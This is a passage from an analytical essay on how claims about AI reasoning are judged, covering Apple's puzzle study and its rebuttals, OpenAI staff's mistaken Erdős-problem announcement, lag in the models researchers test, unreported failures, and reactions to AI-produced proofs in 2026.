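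The team ran each model 25 times at each puzzle size. They mostly used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models, because outsiders could read the intermediate text of these models but not that of OpenAI's reasoning models. They compared each reasoning model with a standard model built on the same base. On the easiest puzzles, the standard models did as well or better. On harder ones, the reasoning models did better, and on the hardest, both kinds scored zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks and began to fail at eight. It also failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings.

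Two other findings were stranger: a model wrote less intermediate text as the puzzles approached the size at which it collapsed, although it had plenty of room to write more, and the model failed at about the same size even when the researchers put the solution procedure in the prompt and it only had to carry it out.

Shojaee and colleagues wrote that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Gary Marcus went further in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, arguing that systems that can't manage the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks are not going to "solve physics".

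### What the critics got right

The most widely shared reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a short paper by Alex Lawsen, who worked for the funder Open Philanthropy. Its best point was that Apple's team had tested the river puzzle with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, a version that has no solution. A model that correctly answered that it couldn't be done would have scored zero. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a retest from the following month, also criticises the study for including unsolvable cases.

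Shojaee and colleagues dropped these cases in a revised version. Their explanation is not very frank. They write that "the puzzle dynamics shift considerably" at six pairs, where a boat for four would suit the problem better, and in their answer to critics they never plainly admit that the original puzzles were impossible. But they are right that most models had already failed at three pairs, which can be solved, so the mistake exaggerated a real failure.

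Lawsen's other main objection was that a model can produce only a limited amount of text. By his estimate each Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens, and Apple's team allowed 64,000.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

With 13 disks or more, the answer doesn't fit within the output limit, so a failure there doesn't show whether a model can reason. Apple's team removed every test with more than 12 disks, but the models had already started to fail at seven or eight, where the list of moves takes up only a few per cent of the space. They also made wrong moves early on, typically around move 40 of the 255 that eight disks require. A model that had run out of room would have stopped partway through a correct list. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning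 of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, an October 2025 retest, supports Apple's team. None of the answers in it were cut short, and it concludes that output limits were not the main cause of failure.

Other critics blamed chance. Models usually pick each token partly at random, so a long enough list will probably contain a mistake. To test this, Shojaee and colleagues turned off the randomness in DeepSeek-R1. The model did slightly worse, solving none of the eight-disk puzzles, compared with 18% before.

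However, that 18% is less damning than it looks. If R1 made errors independently and at the same rate on every move, it would need to get about 99.3% of its moves right to solve eight disks that often. At that rate, it would solve seven disks 43% of the time and nine disks 3% of the time. So a model can seem to reach a limit even when its error rate hasn't changed, because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Dziri and colleagues described this accumulation of errors. It can't fully explain the results, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12.

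The disagreement over computer code was the hardest to settle. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would solve the 15-disk puzzle, and they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials. Apple's team replied that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one may only show that the model remembers it. They compared the request to a student's complaint about having to do integration by hand when software can do it. The AI researcher Lawrence Chan, quoted by The Decoder, asked why anyone should judge the language model by itself when products such as ChatGPT come with tools for running code.

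More data wouldn't resolve this, because Chan is asking what the whole system can do and Apple's team is asking whether the model can follow a procedure. A person told to write out 32,767 moves would also make mistakes or reach for a computer. Nobody would conclude from this that she couldn't reason, but she could probably manage 11 river crossings.

### A joke with Claude as first author

Lawsen meant his paper as satire. Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, wrote most of it, and he listed it as first author until the preprint site's rules required him to remove the name. The paper then went viral, and Fudzilla (2025) reported it as the work of "a top boffin". Lawsen wrote that he realised he had "messed up" when a researcher in the field told him that conference reviewers regularly see submissions of about this quality (quoted in Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*).

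The paper contained a serious error that made it more persuasive. Its first version assumed that a model has to write out the full list of moves again after every move. On that assumption, eight disks would take more than 300,000 tokens, and models would reach the 64,000-token limit at six or seven disks, almost exactly where they had collapsed. Readers pointed out that models don't do this. Without the assumption, models reach the limit at 12 or 13 disks, so the limit no longer explains the collapse. Lawsen now argued that models choose to stop early, and cited one that wrote it would stop "to avoid making this too long". That may account for some failures, but not for a wrong move near the start. He also noted that a human reader, not Claude, had suggested the faulty assumption.

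The joke was right that Apple's study had made a mistake about the boats, and anyone who dismissed it because a chatbot wrote it would have missed that. But its calculation about output limits was wrong, so anyone who welcomed its conclusion would have accepted an error. A third paper, "The Illusion of the Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking", followed within days. Its abstract appears in Economist Writing Every Day's *Illusions of Illusions of Reasoning* (2025).

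Some of the response to Apple's paper had nothing to do with its puzzles. Fudzilla noted that the paper came out when Apple had to explain why it was the only major technology company without a working AI product, implying that Apple was making excuses. World of Weird Things' *when a chatbot becomes a chatgod* describes people on social media calling Apple "a bunch of losers" and complaining about Siri, its voice assistant, but names none of them. The essay also offers a more innocent motive, that Apple was studying the limits of these models before building on them.

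Apple may well have been happy to see its rivals' products look bad, but dismissing its result for that reason would also mean dismissing every favourable result from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which sell the models they test. The critics who checked the river-crossing puzzles found a real error without having to consider Apple's motives.

Sceptics attacked motives as well. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus fairly called Lawsen's paper an "error-ridden joke", but he was guessing when he said that AI enthusiasts were sharing it to save face.

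The paper also brought rewards, at least for people who wrote about it. Marcus reported in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* that more than 150,000 people had read his first post on it, his largest audience ever, and that the Guardian had published an adaptation. According to Daring Fireball's *Seven Replies to the Viral Apple Reasoning Paper* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison thought the paper got far more attention than it deserved because its title appealed to people who consider language models overhyped junk. The paper's first author, Parshin Shojaee, had done the work as an intern, so she had less protection than a senior scientist. There seems to be no report that she or any of her co-authors suffered for it.

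Apple tested models released in early 2025 or before, and developers have replaced them several times since. As with multiplication, nobody seems to have rerun the puzzles on the best models of late 2026. The suggestion of "fundamental barriers" has held up less well than the measurements, because language models have since solved open problems in mathematics.

### Ten solutions that already existed

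OpenAI's staff overclaimed in October 2025, and this time people who believed in the models, including Sébastien Bubeck, were attacked.

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that lists the problems Paul Erdős left behind. When Bloom marks a problem "open", he means he doesn't know of a solution. Erdős scattered his problems over more than a thousand papers, so it is easy to miss one. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on the site went from open to solved, and some of the solutions were years old, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).

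Bubeck began with an accurate claim. Around 11 October he posted that GPT-5 was "superhuman at literature search", and joked that it had solved an Erdős problem by realising that someone else had solved it 20 years earlier. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025), the mathematician Mark Sellke then reported that GPT-5 had dealt with ten problems "listed as open" and made progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, turned this into "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

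Bloom replied that it was "a dramatic misrepresentation" to say GPT-5 had "found solutions" to "previously unsolved" problems. GPT-5 had found papers he hadn't known about that already solved them. His correction was entirely about the facts, and it was decisive because "previously unsolved" was false, even though "found solutions" could mean either solving the problems or finding existing solutions.

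The ridicule came from more famous people. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing". Yann LeCun, then at Meta, wrote, "Hoisted by their own GPTards." Both worked for OpenAI's competitors. In *Erdosgate*, Marcus cited Bubeck's "Sparks" paper as an earlier case of overselling and wrote that he knew nobody who believed Bubeck's explanation.

The Decoder reported that the researchers deleted most of the posts and admitted the mistake. In a long explanation, Bubeck said his posts had "created a lot of unnecessary confusion". He said he had been excited about a tool that helps researchers find their way through existing work, and that he now saw the moment called for "a more serious tone". His first post supports this account, since it openly described a literature search, but the later wording does not. The Decoder pointed out that he had used the ambiguous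 phrase despite knowing what GPT-5 had actually done.

Some of the mockery then understated what the model had done. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had "scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them as its own". It was people at OpenAI who had credited the model with the solutions. Finding them was still an achievement, because Bloom, who knows these problems better than almost anyone, had missed the papers. The mathematician Terence Tao considered this kind of search one of the most immediate uses of AI in his field.

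Two hobbyists soon made the same mistake. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a student at Cambridge, posted a proof on Bloom's site that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained from GPT-5.2. He wrote that, as far as they knew, no language model had yet solved an Erdős problem on its own before humans did. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved the problem in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake, asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully, and called the experience "gut-wrenching". By 4 January the pair had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve a different problem, and nobody could find an earlier solution. They later wrote a paper with Tao and other mathematicians.

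Barreto and Weil are the most useful comparison in the episode because they made nearly the same claim about AI and were wrong for the same reason. If mathematicians had been punishing people for believing that models can do mathematics, they would have punished Barreto too. Instead they corrected him and then worked with him. He had hedged his claim and posted it where experts would check it, and he had no product to sell, while Weil did not hedge and spoke for a company with billions of dollars at stake.

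Weil was more careful by January 2026, when he told MIT Technology Review that he didn't think models could yet make groundbreaking discoveries, according to The Decoder's *2026 will be for science what 2025 was for software engineering*. He left OpenAI in April, six months after the post. Quartz (2026) reported that two other executives were also leaving and that the company was moving his group's work into other teams, so there is no good reason to attribute his exit to the Erdős post. Bubeck stayed at OpenAI, whose model did solve an Erdős problem the following May.

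Bloom has since helped to build a stricter test, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026). It gave five AI models 68 problems that were still open in August 2026, chosen for their interest and difficulty, with a budget of $300 per problem. The models had to produce proofs that a computer could check. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%), and the other four models solved none. GPT-5 had produced no new solutions to the ten problems that Weil announced.

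### Method, motive and person

| Result | Criticism of method | Attacks on motive or person | What the authors changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication (2023) | Doubts about the experiments, with no known error | None described, but Choi found the reactions emotional | Nothing known |
| Apple's puzzles (June 2025) | Impossible river crossings, output limits, no use of code | Apple was making excuses; its staff were "losers" | Dropped the impossible and longest puzzles, kept the conclusion |
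| Erdős posts (October 2025) | The problems already had solutions | OpenAI was hyping its product; public mockery by rivals | Deleted most posts and admitted the mistake |

Both sides gave and received rough treatment. The harshest words from anyone prominent were aimed at OpenAI, whose staff had overpraised a model. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that only sceptics suffer for their views, but it doesn't show that proponents are punished for theirs. Hassabis, who runs a laboratory that builds language models, was objecting to a competitor's false announcement, not to the belief that such models can do mathematics.

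The attacks also roughly matched the size of the errors. Weil's claim was false, and he had to withdraw it. Apple's team made one embarrassing mistake and overreached in its conclusions, and critics attacked the study hard, though its main measurements held up. No one has pointed to an error by Choi's group, and she describes nothing worse than heated questions. One would expect this pattern if critics were mainly responding to evidence. But it may only reflect what got recorded, since LeCun's joke is public and the remarks to Choi are known only from her recollection.

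The three results also differ too much to be a fair test of double standards. Two are long research papers, while OpenAI's claim was a handful of social media posts. Readers should be quicker to mock a careless post than a careful paper, whatever their conclusions.

They are also famous because people fought over them, so they can't show how common such attacks are. Suppose that 100 sceptical and 100 enthusiastic papers appear in a year, and that colleagues respond with personal insults to 20 of the sceptical papers and 5 of the enthusiastic ones. Anyone who picks one well-known quarrel from each side will find insults in both and conclude that the treatment is equal, although sceptics were four times as likely to be insulted. The two quarrels would look the same if the numbers were reversed.

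Measuring the risk requires counting the papers that nobody attacked. Choi's remark that no one had ever questioned her experiments in this way before is the only evidence about unattacked papers from the three cases, and it relies on her memory of her own papers.

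## How could social pressure distort what is published?

Most papers never start a public dispute, and a researcher who fears one can choose another topic, test a different model or soften a sentence without anyone outside her group knowing. She could also make these choices for reasons other than social pressure. She may use an old model because she already has the code for it. Or she may respond to an ordinary incentive, such as journal editors' preference for striking results, which would affect her whichever side the results favoured.

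### Choosing a topic

When Google's BERT began breaking records in 2018, Anna Rogers's research group decided it had to work on the model because it was the trend. Rogers, then a young postdoctoral researcher, told Quanta Magazine that she just accepted this, saying, "Who am I to say that the field is wrong?"

That was pressure to conform in choice of subject, not in opinion, since a paper on BERT could praise the model or expose its weaknesses. The later disapproval of papers about GPT-3 was not mainly aimed at an opinion either, but its effect was more lopsided.

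Thais (2024) argues in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* that hype narrows what researchers study. She defines AI hype as claims about performance or capability that are not supported by sound experiments or rigorous theory. If funders believe that ever larger models will soon produce AGI, they pay for larger models, which draws researchers to that work, and students conclude that other approaches will not succeed. Private investment in AI reached about $93.5 billion in 2022, 18 times the 2013 figure. Investors also expect quick returns, which creates what Thais calls the "novelty trap" (a borrowed term), in which researchers benefit from exaggerating how fast and original their work is and from saying less about whether it is safe or reliable.

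Thais bases this argument on other people's studies and does not measure how many researchers changed topic. The mechanism is plausible, but it is an ordinary incentive, since a sceptic who needs a salary might also join a project on larger models and keep her doubts. Social pressure may add to this incentive when researchers misjudge their colleagues' views. The NLP researchers who overestimated support for scaling in 2022 had reason to expect little enthusiasm for other approaches, even though most of their reviewers would have shared their doubts about scaling.

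### Choosing which model to test

*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) criticizes NLP researchers for reacting to hype by understating what the best systems could do. One of its main examples is that researchers tested older models.

He randomly sampled ten papers about pretrained language models from the analysis track of a leading 2021 conference. None examined a model released since the summer of 2019, and five examined only BERT. The median lag between a model's release and the paper about it was nearly three years. When he repeated the exercise for another conference in late 2021, the median was two years.

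The choice of model could reverse a conclusion. BERT did slightly worse than chance on one small set of commonsense puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, while a newer model, DeBERTa, got 96% right. DeBERTa ran on nearly the same code as BERT, so researchers could often have tested it too with little extra work.

Bowman did not accuse the researchers of choosing weak models on purpose. Careful analysis takes time, and a researcher trying to explain an effect others have seen has good reason to use the same model. Ten papers is also a small sample. In 2026, three groups measured similar lags on a much larger scale, though mostly in applied research, especially medicine.

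The largest of these studies, *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), used a language model to sort through 112,303 records and found 18,574 papers that tested language models on tasks in medicine, law, education, programming, science and other fields. It then compared the best model in each paper with the best one available when that paper's tests were run. It measured the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The median gap was 10.45 points, about a third more than the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about four points a year.

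The size of that gap is uncertain. Most papers do not give a test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed one 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers that gave a date and could be scored, the median gap was much smaller, at 3.5 points.

Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, measured the age of the models tested in 1,845 publications rather than their ability. The median age of the newest model in each paper was 246 days at publication in 2023, 557 days in 2025 and 531 days in 2026. In 2026, 97% of the papers whose model had an identifiable successor came out after that successor. Gabashvili points out that this doesn't make their findings wrong, since the successor may fail at the same task.

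Slow journals explain only part of the delay, so faster peer review would help less than one might expect. Among articles with usable dates, the model studied was typically 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript, and publication took another 137 days. For four fifths of the articles published after a successor's release, the successor was already out when the journal received the manuscript.

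The most careful experiments can test the oldest models. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) found that the median randomised trial in medicine tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for preprints. They attribute this lag to the choice of model rather than the slowness of trials, because 62% of the trials tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating. Among studies of model families still in development, trials were no further behind than other study designs.

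That inference is weaker than it sounds, because it is hard to tell whether a team chose an old model or ran a trial so slowly that a current model became old. A team that began a trial in early 2023 with GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, and published two years later would also count as having tested a discontinued family. The comparison among current families included only 22 trials.

Social pressure is one possible reason a researcher would choose to test an old model. If people were choosing weak models to make AI look bad, papers with negative conclusions should use models further behind the best available. Gringras and Salahshoor tested for this and found that negative papers used models 0.29 points closer to the best model than positive papers did, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

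The result is surprising even if nobody chose models to get a particular outcome, because weaker models should fail more often. Perhaps researchers give newer models harder tasks. A language model labelled the papers "negative" or "positive" from their abstracts, so some labels will be wrong. But this is the best evidence about motives for choosing models, and it counts against the idea that sceptics get their results by testing weaker systems. It can't show whether pressure stopped someone from writing a paper at all.

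Convenience is a better explanation for the lag. Older models may be cheaper, more familiar or easier to obtain, although Gringras and Salahshoor did not measure how much each of these matters. Convenience probably also explains why many papers omit model settings. Among the papers they could check in full on models with an optional reasoning mode, only 21% reported whether the mode was on. Readers therefore often cannot tell whether such a model was using its reasoning mode when it failed a logic test.

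### Attempts that nobody reports

The omissions so far mostly make models look worse. Leaving out failed attempts makes them look better.

Suppose a model has an independent 10% chance of solving a certain kind of problem on each attempt. The chance that it fails 20 times in a row is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A researcher who runs it 20 times therefore has about an 88% chance of getting at least one success to report.

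If a researcher gives a model 20 attempts and reports one success without mentioning the others, her readers learn very little about how good the model is. Suppose its success rate is either 10% or 50%. A success on a single attempt would be five times as likely at the higher rate. But at least one success in 20 attempts is 88% likely at 10% and almost certain at 50%, so it is only 1.14 times as likely at the higher rate. Readers who assume there was one attempt will think they have much stronger evidence than they do.

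A sceptic can make the same mistake in reverse by treating one failure as typical. A model that succeeds 90% of the time has an 88% chance of failing at least once in 20 attempts, and a screenshot of that failure doesn't show whether the model fails occasionally or always.

How much unreported failures matter depends on the claim. A correct proof remains correct even if the model needed a thousand attempts to find it, but readers need to know the number of failures to judge whether the model is likely to solve the next problem and what that would cost. A test like *FrontierMath Erdős* avoids this difficulty by reporting every failure.

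In *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, Mossel (2026) makes four complaints about reports that language models have made discoveries by reasoning, one of which is that failures go unreported. As with GPT-3, developers keep changing their models and the training data is secret, so nobody can rule out that the answer was in it. Researchers also rarely publish the full conversation with the model, so readers can't tell how much of the idea came from the user. Finally, Mossel notes that users may declare a result new after reading model output that describes an unsuccessful search for it.

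He concludes that such claims fail the philosopher Karl Popper's test, that a scientific statement must be refutable by evidence. This goes too far, because critics quickly refuted the mistaken claims that OpenAI's staff and Kevin Barreto made about Erdős problems. A claim of novelty is easy to refute if someone knows the earlier work, but much harder to prove, because failing to find an earlier solution doesn't show that none exists.

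Mossel wants the training code, a searchable copy of the training data, the model and the full transcript made public before anyone accepts a claim of machine discovery. Few leading models could meet this standard, though he says IBM's Granite family comes with its data, training procedure and weights. The transcript would be the easiest to supply, and it would have helped readers of the unit distance proof, who had only a rewritten summary of the model's work.

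Ordinary incentives explain most of why failures go unpublished. A success is easier to publish than 19 failures and, for a company, easier to sell. Even a researcher with no opinion about machine reasoning would have the same reason to leave the failures out. This would happen without a company's internal review of papers, though such a review could make it worse by removing embarrassing results.

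In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a program to search the abstracts of 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. They looked for null statements, which are explicit claims of no effect, no relationship or no difference. The share of abstracts without a null statement had been falling, then rose after ChatGPT came out, which may seem to show that negative results are disappearing. The rise was sharper in medicine, where more researchers work with AI.

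The study did not single out papers about what AI can do. Even if it had, it could not have shown which side was being silenced, because null statements can favour either side. A sceptic would welcome "The model did no better than chance", and a proponent would welcome "Changing the names in the puzzle had no effect on accuracy". The program also couldn't distinguish a failed prediction from a result the researchers had expected.

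Bao and colleagues suggest that AI use may have contributed. When they asked 26 language models to propose hypotheses for existing research problems, every model hypothesized no effect less often than human scientists, who did so in only 0.8% of papers. Scientists who take ideas from these models might therefore test fewer such hypotheses. AI may also lead them to questions with so much data that nearly every effect is statistically detectable. Polishing prose with AI does not seem to be enough to reduce null statements, since their proportion did not change when a model polished 100,000 old abstracts. These explanations concern tools and topics, and the study offers no evidence that anyone was afraid to report a null result.

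### Tests that a model has to fail

A sceptical result can also be an artefact of how researchers built the test. In the late 2010s, some began to collect questions by letting people interact with a model and rewarding them for finding questions it got wrong. The final test then consisted mostly or entirely of questions the model had got wrong.

Bowman points out that the absolute score on such a test is almost useless as a measure of ability. If a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the new test keeps only the 100 it missed, it will score zero on that test. A second model that also gets 900 right, but shares only half of the first model's mistakes, will score 50%. The two models were equally good on the original questions, so the difference reflects how similar their mistakes are.

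One could do the same to a person. People who label sentences for these tests often disagree about matters of judgement, so even a careful, qualified reader will sometimes differ from the majority. She would score zero on a test made only of the sentences where she differed.

Such collections can still help researchers find weaknesses, but quoting the score without saying how the questions were chosen is misleading. Talmor and colleagues, for example, used results from such a test to say that language models "do not take into account the presence of negation in sentences". Bowman also criticises the Stochastic Parrots paper for describing a related filtering method as the careful removal of misleading cues, and then using the results to argue that no understanding was taking place.

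Authors may accept a damning score more readily when they already dislike the model. But convenience would be enough to explain why they cite a score without saying how the questions came about, because that explanation is longer than the half sentence it takes to give the score.

### Wording, titles and review

Researchers can write a misleading abstract for a well-designed experiment. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts in their collection state conclusions about AI in general rather than about the models tested. The odds of this rose by about 23% a year. A team might find that GPT-4o mini, with no tools and no reasoning mode, makes poor diagnoses, and write that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A newspaper could shorten this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". Similarly, a good score on a set of written cases can be reported as "AI outperforms doctors".

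Broad claims attract even more attention in titles than in abstracts. "The Illusion of Thinking" and "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" both suggest a verdict on machine minds, and both attracted far more readers than they would have as "Four puzzles and several models" or "Some unusual tasks for GPT-4". The ordinary incentive to attract attention can explain why both titles are so broad, whereas hostility to one view can't, since the papers reach opposite conclusions.

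Overclaims in the body of a paper sometimes take years to correct. In 2018, Hassan and colleagues claimed that their translation system had reached human parity, and several later studies found that this badly overstated its ability. In 2023, researchers reported that the AI system GNoME had discovered 2.2 million new crystal structures. Mossel cites two materials specialists who later argued that many of these were unstable or trivial variations on known compounds.

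Criticism of hype can also go too far. Thais objects to researchers who called a Go-playing program "superhuman" and said that it learned "without human knowledge", because people who understood the game had designed it. She is right that the second phrase needs explaining, but the program played better than any human, so "superhuman" fairly described its play. If reviewers treated every impressive adjective as hype, authors would have to understate some true results.

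Bowman suggests that peer review in his field "already polices overclaiming to a significant extent", while unsupported negative claims can pass as modesty. If so, the claim that a model reasons would need more defending than the claim that it merely retrieves.

Social pressure is most likely to matter during peer review, because reviewers are colleagues with power over an author's career. The evidence is thin, however. Bowman reports no acceptance rates and names no author whom reviewers treated unfairly. He also gives a respectable reason for reviewers to be harder on claims that models succeed than on claims that they fail. Impressive benchmark scores had so often led to disappointment that it was rational to be extremely sceptical of new ones. Inside a company, the imbalance may run the other way, since managers who review papers have more reason to worry about an unflattering sentence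 than a flattering one.

Bowman's experience suggests that academics could at least raise the matter. His paper passed peer review, and two people one might have expected to resent it, Rogers and Tal Linzen, commented on drafts. Linzen had written an award-winning paper that Bowman criticises by name.

### What later papers cite

Linzen's paper had cited a 2017 study in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang added misleading sentences to SQuAD, a test in which a system reads a passage and answers questions about it. The additions badly misled the software but not people. The table gives the scores Bowman collected, on a scale of 0 to 100 that measures how closely each answer matches the correct one.

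| System | Year | Original test | Misleading version 1 | Misleading version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

In two years, models' shortfall from a perfect score fell from 61 points to 31 on one misleading version of the test, and from 50 to 23 on the other. Researchers nevertheless kept citing the 2017 result as though it described the latest systems. Linzen cited it in 2020 to support a claim about "current deep learning systems", and other widely cited papers did something similar.

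They were wrong more about the size of the weakness than about its existence. XLNet still scored 20 points lower on the first misleading version than on the original test, and 12 points lower on the second. In 2020 it would have been accurate to write that such additions still confused the best models tested, but only about half as much as they had confused those of 2017.

Researchers also cited arguments as if they proved more than they did. Bowman accepts Bender and Koller's claim that a system can't learn meaning, as they define it, from text alone. But under their definition, a translation program could have a rich internal model of the world, use it to choose every word and still have no access to meaning. The argument therefore doesn't predict whether the program will translate well.

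Utama and colleagues nonetheless cited Bender and Koller for the finding that language models succeed by exploiting biased patterns, which is a claim about behaviour. Jang and Lukasiewicz cited them to justify a new training technique, but it still used only text and so could not have solved the problem Bender and Koller described. Bender and Koller are partly to blame for the confusion, because they had added predictions about behaviour to their argument, such as the failed one about arithmetic.

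The habit has continued since those models were replaced. In a passage on the much more capable language models of the early 2020s, Thais cites Bender and Koller as though they had shown why models do well on benchmarks. Her main example of performance that doesn't generalise is a 2019 experiment that Bender and Koller also cited, and she does say that it tested BERT, an earlier model. Mossel writes that changing the names or numbers in school mathematics problems makes models' performance "collapse", but does not say which models. Both are warning readers against unsupported claims about AI, and neither has an obvious reason to fear colleagues who disagree.

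Old failures are still cited largely because copying a familiar citation is easier than checking whether it still holds. Ordinary incentives explain why they are cited for longer than old successes. Developers run each new model on the tests its predecessor did well on, because they want to advertise an improvement, but few people have a similar reason to repeat a test that an old model failed. That may be why the old results on Apple's puzzles and on multiplication are still the latest available.

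### A rule for reporting failures

Bowman proposed a rule for anyone who describes a model's failure, or who reviews a paper that does. The author should make clear:

1. what kind of model failed;
2. whether it is much less capable than the best current system for the task;
3. whether someone designed the test to trick that model or one like it.

Following the rule adds only a sentence or two to a paper and would have prevented most of the misleading citations above. Linzen, for example, would have had to say that the systems in the 2017 study were well behind those of 2020. Researchers can follow the rule without changing their opinion on whether models understand or reason.

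Bowman left out an equivalent for successes, reasoning that people usually repeat those with the next generation of models. That is true of benchmarks but not of a single discovery, which nobody needs to make twice. Mossel's complaints suggest that an author reporting a discovery should say how many times the model tried, what help it had from people, and how thoroughly someone searched for an earlier solution. If OpenAI's staff had addressed the last point before posting about the Erdős problems, they would have had little to announce beyond a good literature search.

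Some underclaiming might be deliberate. Bowman thought that researchers who worry about harmful uses of AI could be tempted to stress its limitations, in the hope that fewer organisations would use it. He expected this to backfire. Suppose an employer uses a language model to sort job applications, and a researcher tells him that such systems don't understand language. The employer can see that the model saves him time and picks candidates he likes. If the researcher later warns him that it discriminates against some applicants, he has less reason to believe her, even though this time she is right. His own experience won't correct him, because the harm falls on the applicants the model rejects.

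Bowman's argument is persuasive, but he did not test it or identify anyone who had underclaimed on purpose. Overclaiming can harm people more directly. Thais describes a widely used hospital program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its maker had advertised good performance, but an outside audit found that the program missed most cases and raised many false alarms.

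Bowman also feared that a field that played down its progress would be unprepared for what came next. Writing about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he expected large effects on education, medicine and law over "many years or decades".

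## Did reputations follow the evidence in 2026?

Whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on who produced it, so mathematics is a good place to see whether people judge AI by the evidence. Many of the AI proofs of 2026 were also written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so a mathematician who distrusts OpenAI can accept such a theorem without trusting the company.

A correct proof shows what a model can do, but not how it did it. By the end of 2026, anyone who had predicted that language models would never solve a famous open problem had been proved wrong, but people who had said only that models don't reason could keep that view. Kambhampati, for example, accepted the unit distance result and still held to his hypothesis that models perform approximate retrieval.

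### The unit distance conjecture

Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number of unit distances among *n* points grows only slightly faster than *n*, which rules out growth like *n*¹⁺ᶜ for any fixed *c* above zero. In May, OpenAI's model disproved the conjecture by constructing sets of points that achieve such growth. Mathematicians then published a simplified construction in which *c* is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. With *c* this small, the extra factor *n*ᶜ doesn't reach 2 until *n* has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits, but any positive *c* refutes the conjecture.

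Several mathematicians added signed comments to that paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Thomas Bloom, who had corrected OpenAI's false announcement about Erdős problems in October 2025, called the new result "surprising and impressive". A month before the result, he had put the problem on a list of the ten best Erdős problems, because some people had concluded from AI's earlier successes that all of Erdős's problems were trivial. He expected AI to make progress on a couple of the ten eventually, but not that soon. He was a little less surprised when he learned that the model had found a counterexample that generalised Erdős's own construction.

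Bloom reached opposite judgments of two announcements the same company made seven months apart, because one was false and the other was true. Reputations should follow the evidence in this way. But he and the others had agreed to write about the result, so they are not a representative sample of the field.

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who runs a group on automatic theorem proving at Cambridge, heard the news from Sébastien Bubeck in a video call. He misunderstood and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent the evening adjusting his view of the world, and was relieved the next morning to learn the model had disproved it. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, though he didn't say this had happened. A proof seemed to need a major new idea, and a model having one would have disturbed him.

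It was useful that Gowers had published what would change his mind, and four months later it changed. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026), he wrote that language models "can clearly" prove interesting theorems without the insights his group had been looking for, so one of the main motivations for the group's work had disappeared.

### Hundreds of results and the exponential time hypothesis

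On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results at once, on the recommendation of an advisory group that included Gowers. Among them was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems no practical algorithm can approximate the answer even slightly better than a standard method does. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked towards a proof for many years. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson 2026) includes the text messages she sent that night to Aaronson, her husband. She found the paper "horribly written" and full of irrelevant citations, but wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". She had spent only an evening with the paper, but her description sounds like the kind of idea that Gowers had said in May would disturb him.

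Over the next few days, the mathematics site Proofs and Prompts collected responses in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). Roman Sauer wrote that he was "stunned" to see one of his favourite techniques in two of OpenAI's solutions. Xiaolei Wu found that almost all the major open problems in his field had been solved, about a year earlier than he had expected. He wrote that some people were still claiming that the problems solved in their own fields were not so important, "but I guess I had already passed that stage".

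Wu's remark is the plainest description of a change of mind in the collection, and it also shows that others had not changed theirs. They might have been right that some of the problems were unimportant. But it is suspicious if people call a problem unimportant only after a machine solves it. Bloom's list was a good precaution against this because he published it beforehand.

The hosts asked contributors to sign with their names but leave out their affiliations and career stages, to make it clear that mathematicians were "all in this together". This spares students from having their rank held against them, but it also means readers can't tell whether students spoke as freely as professors.

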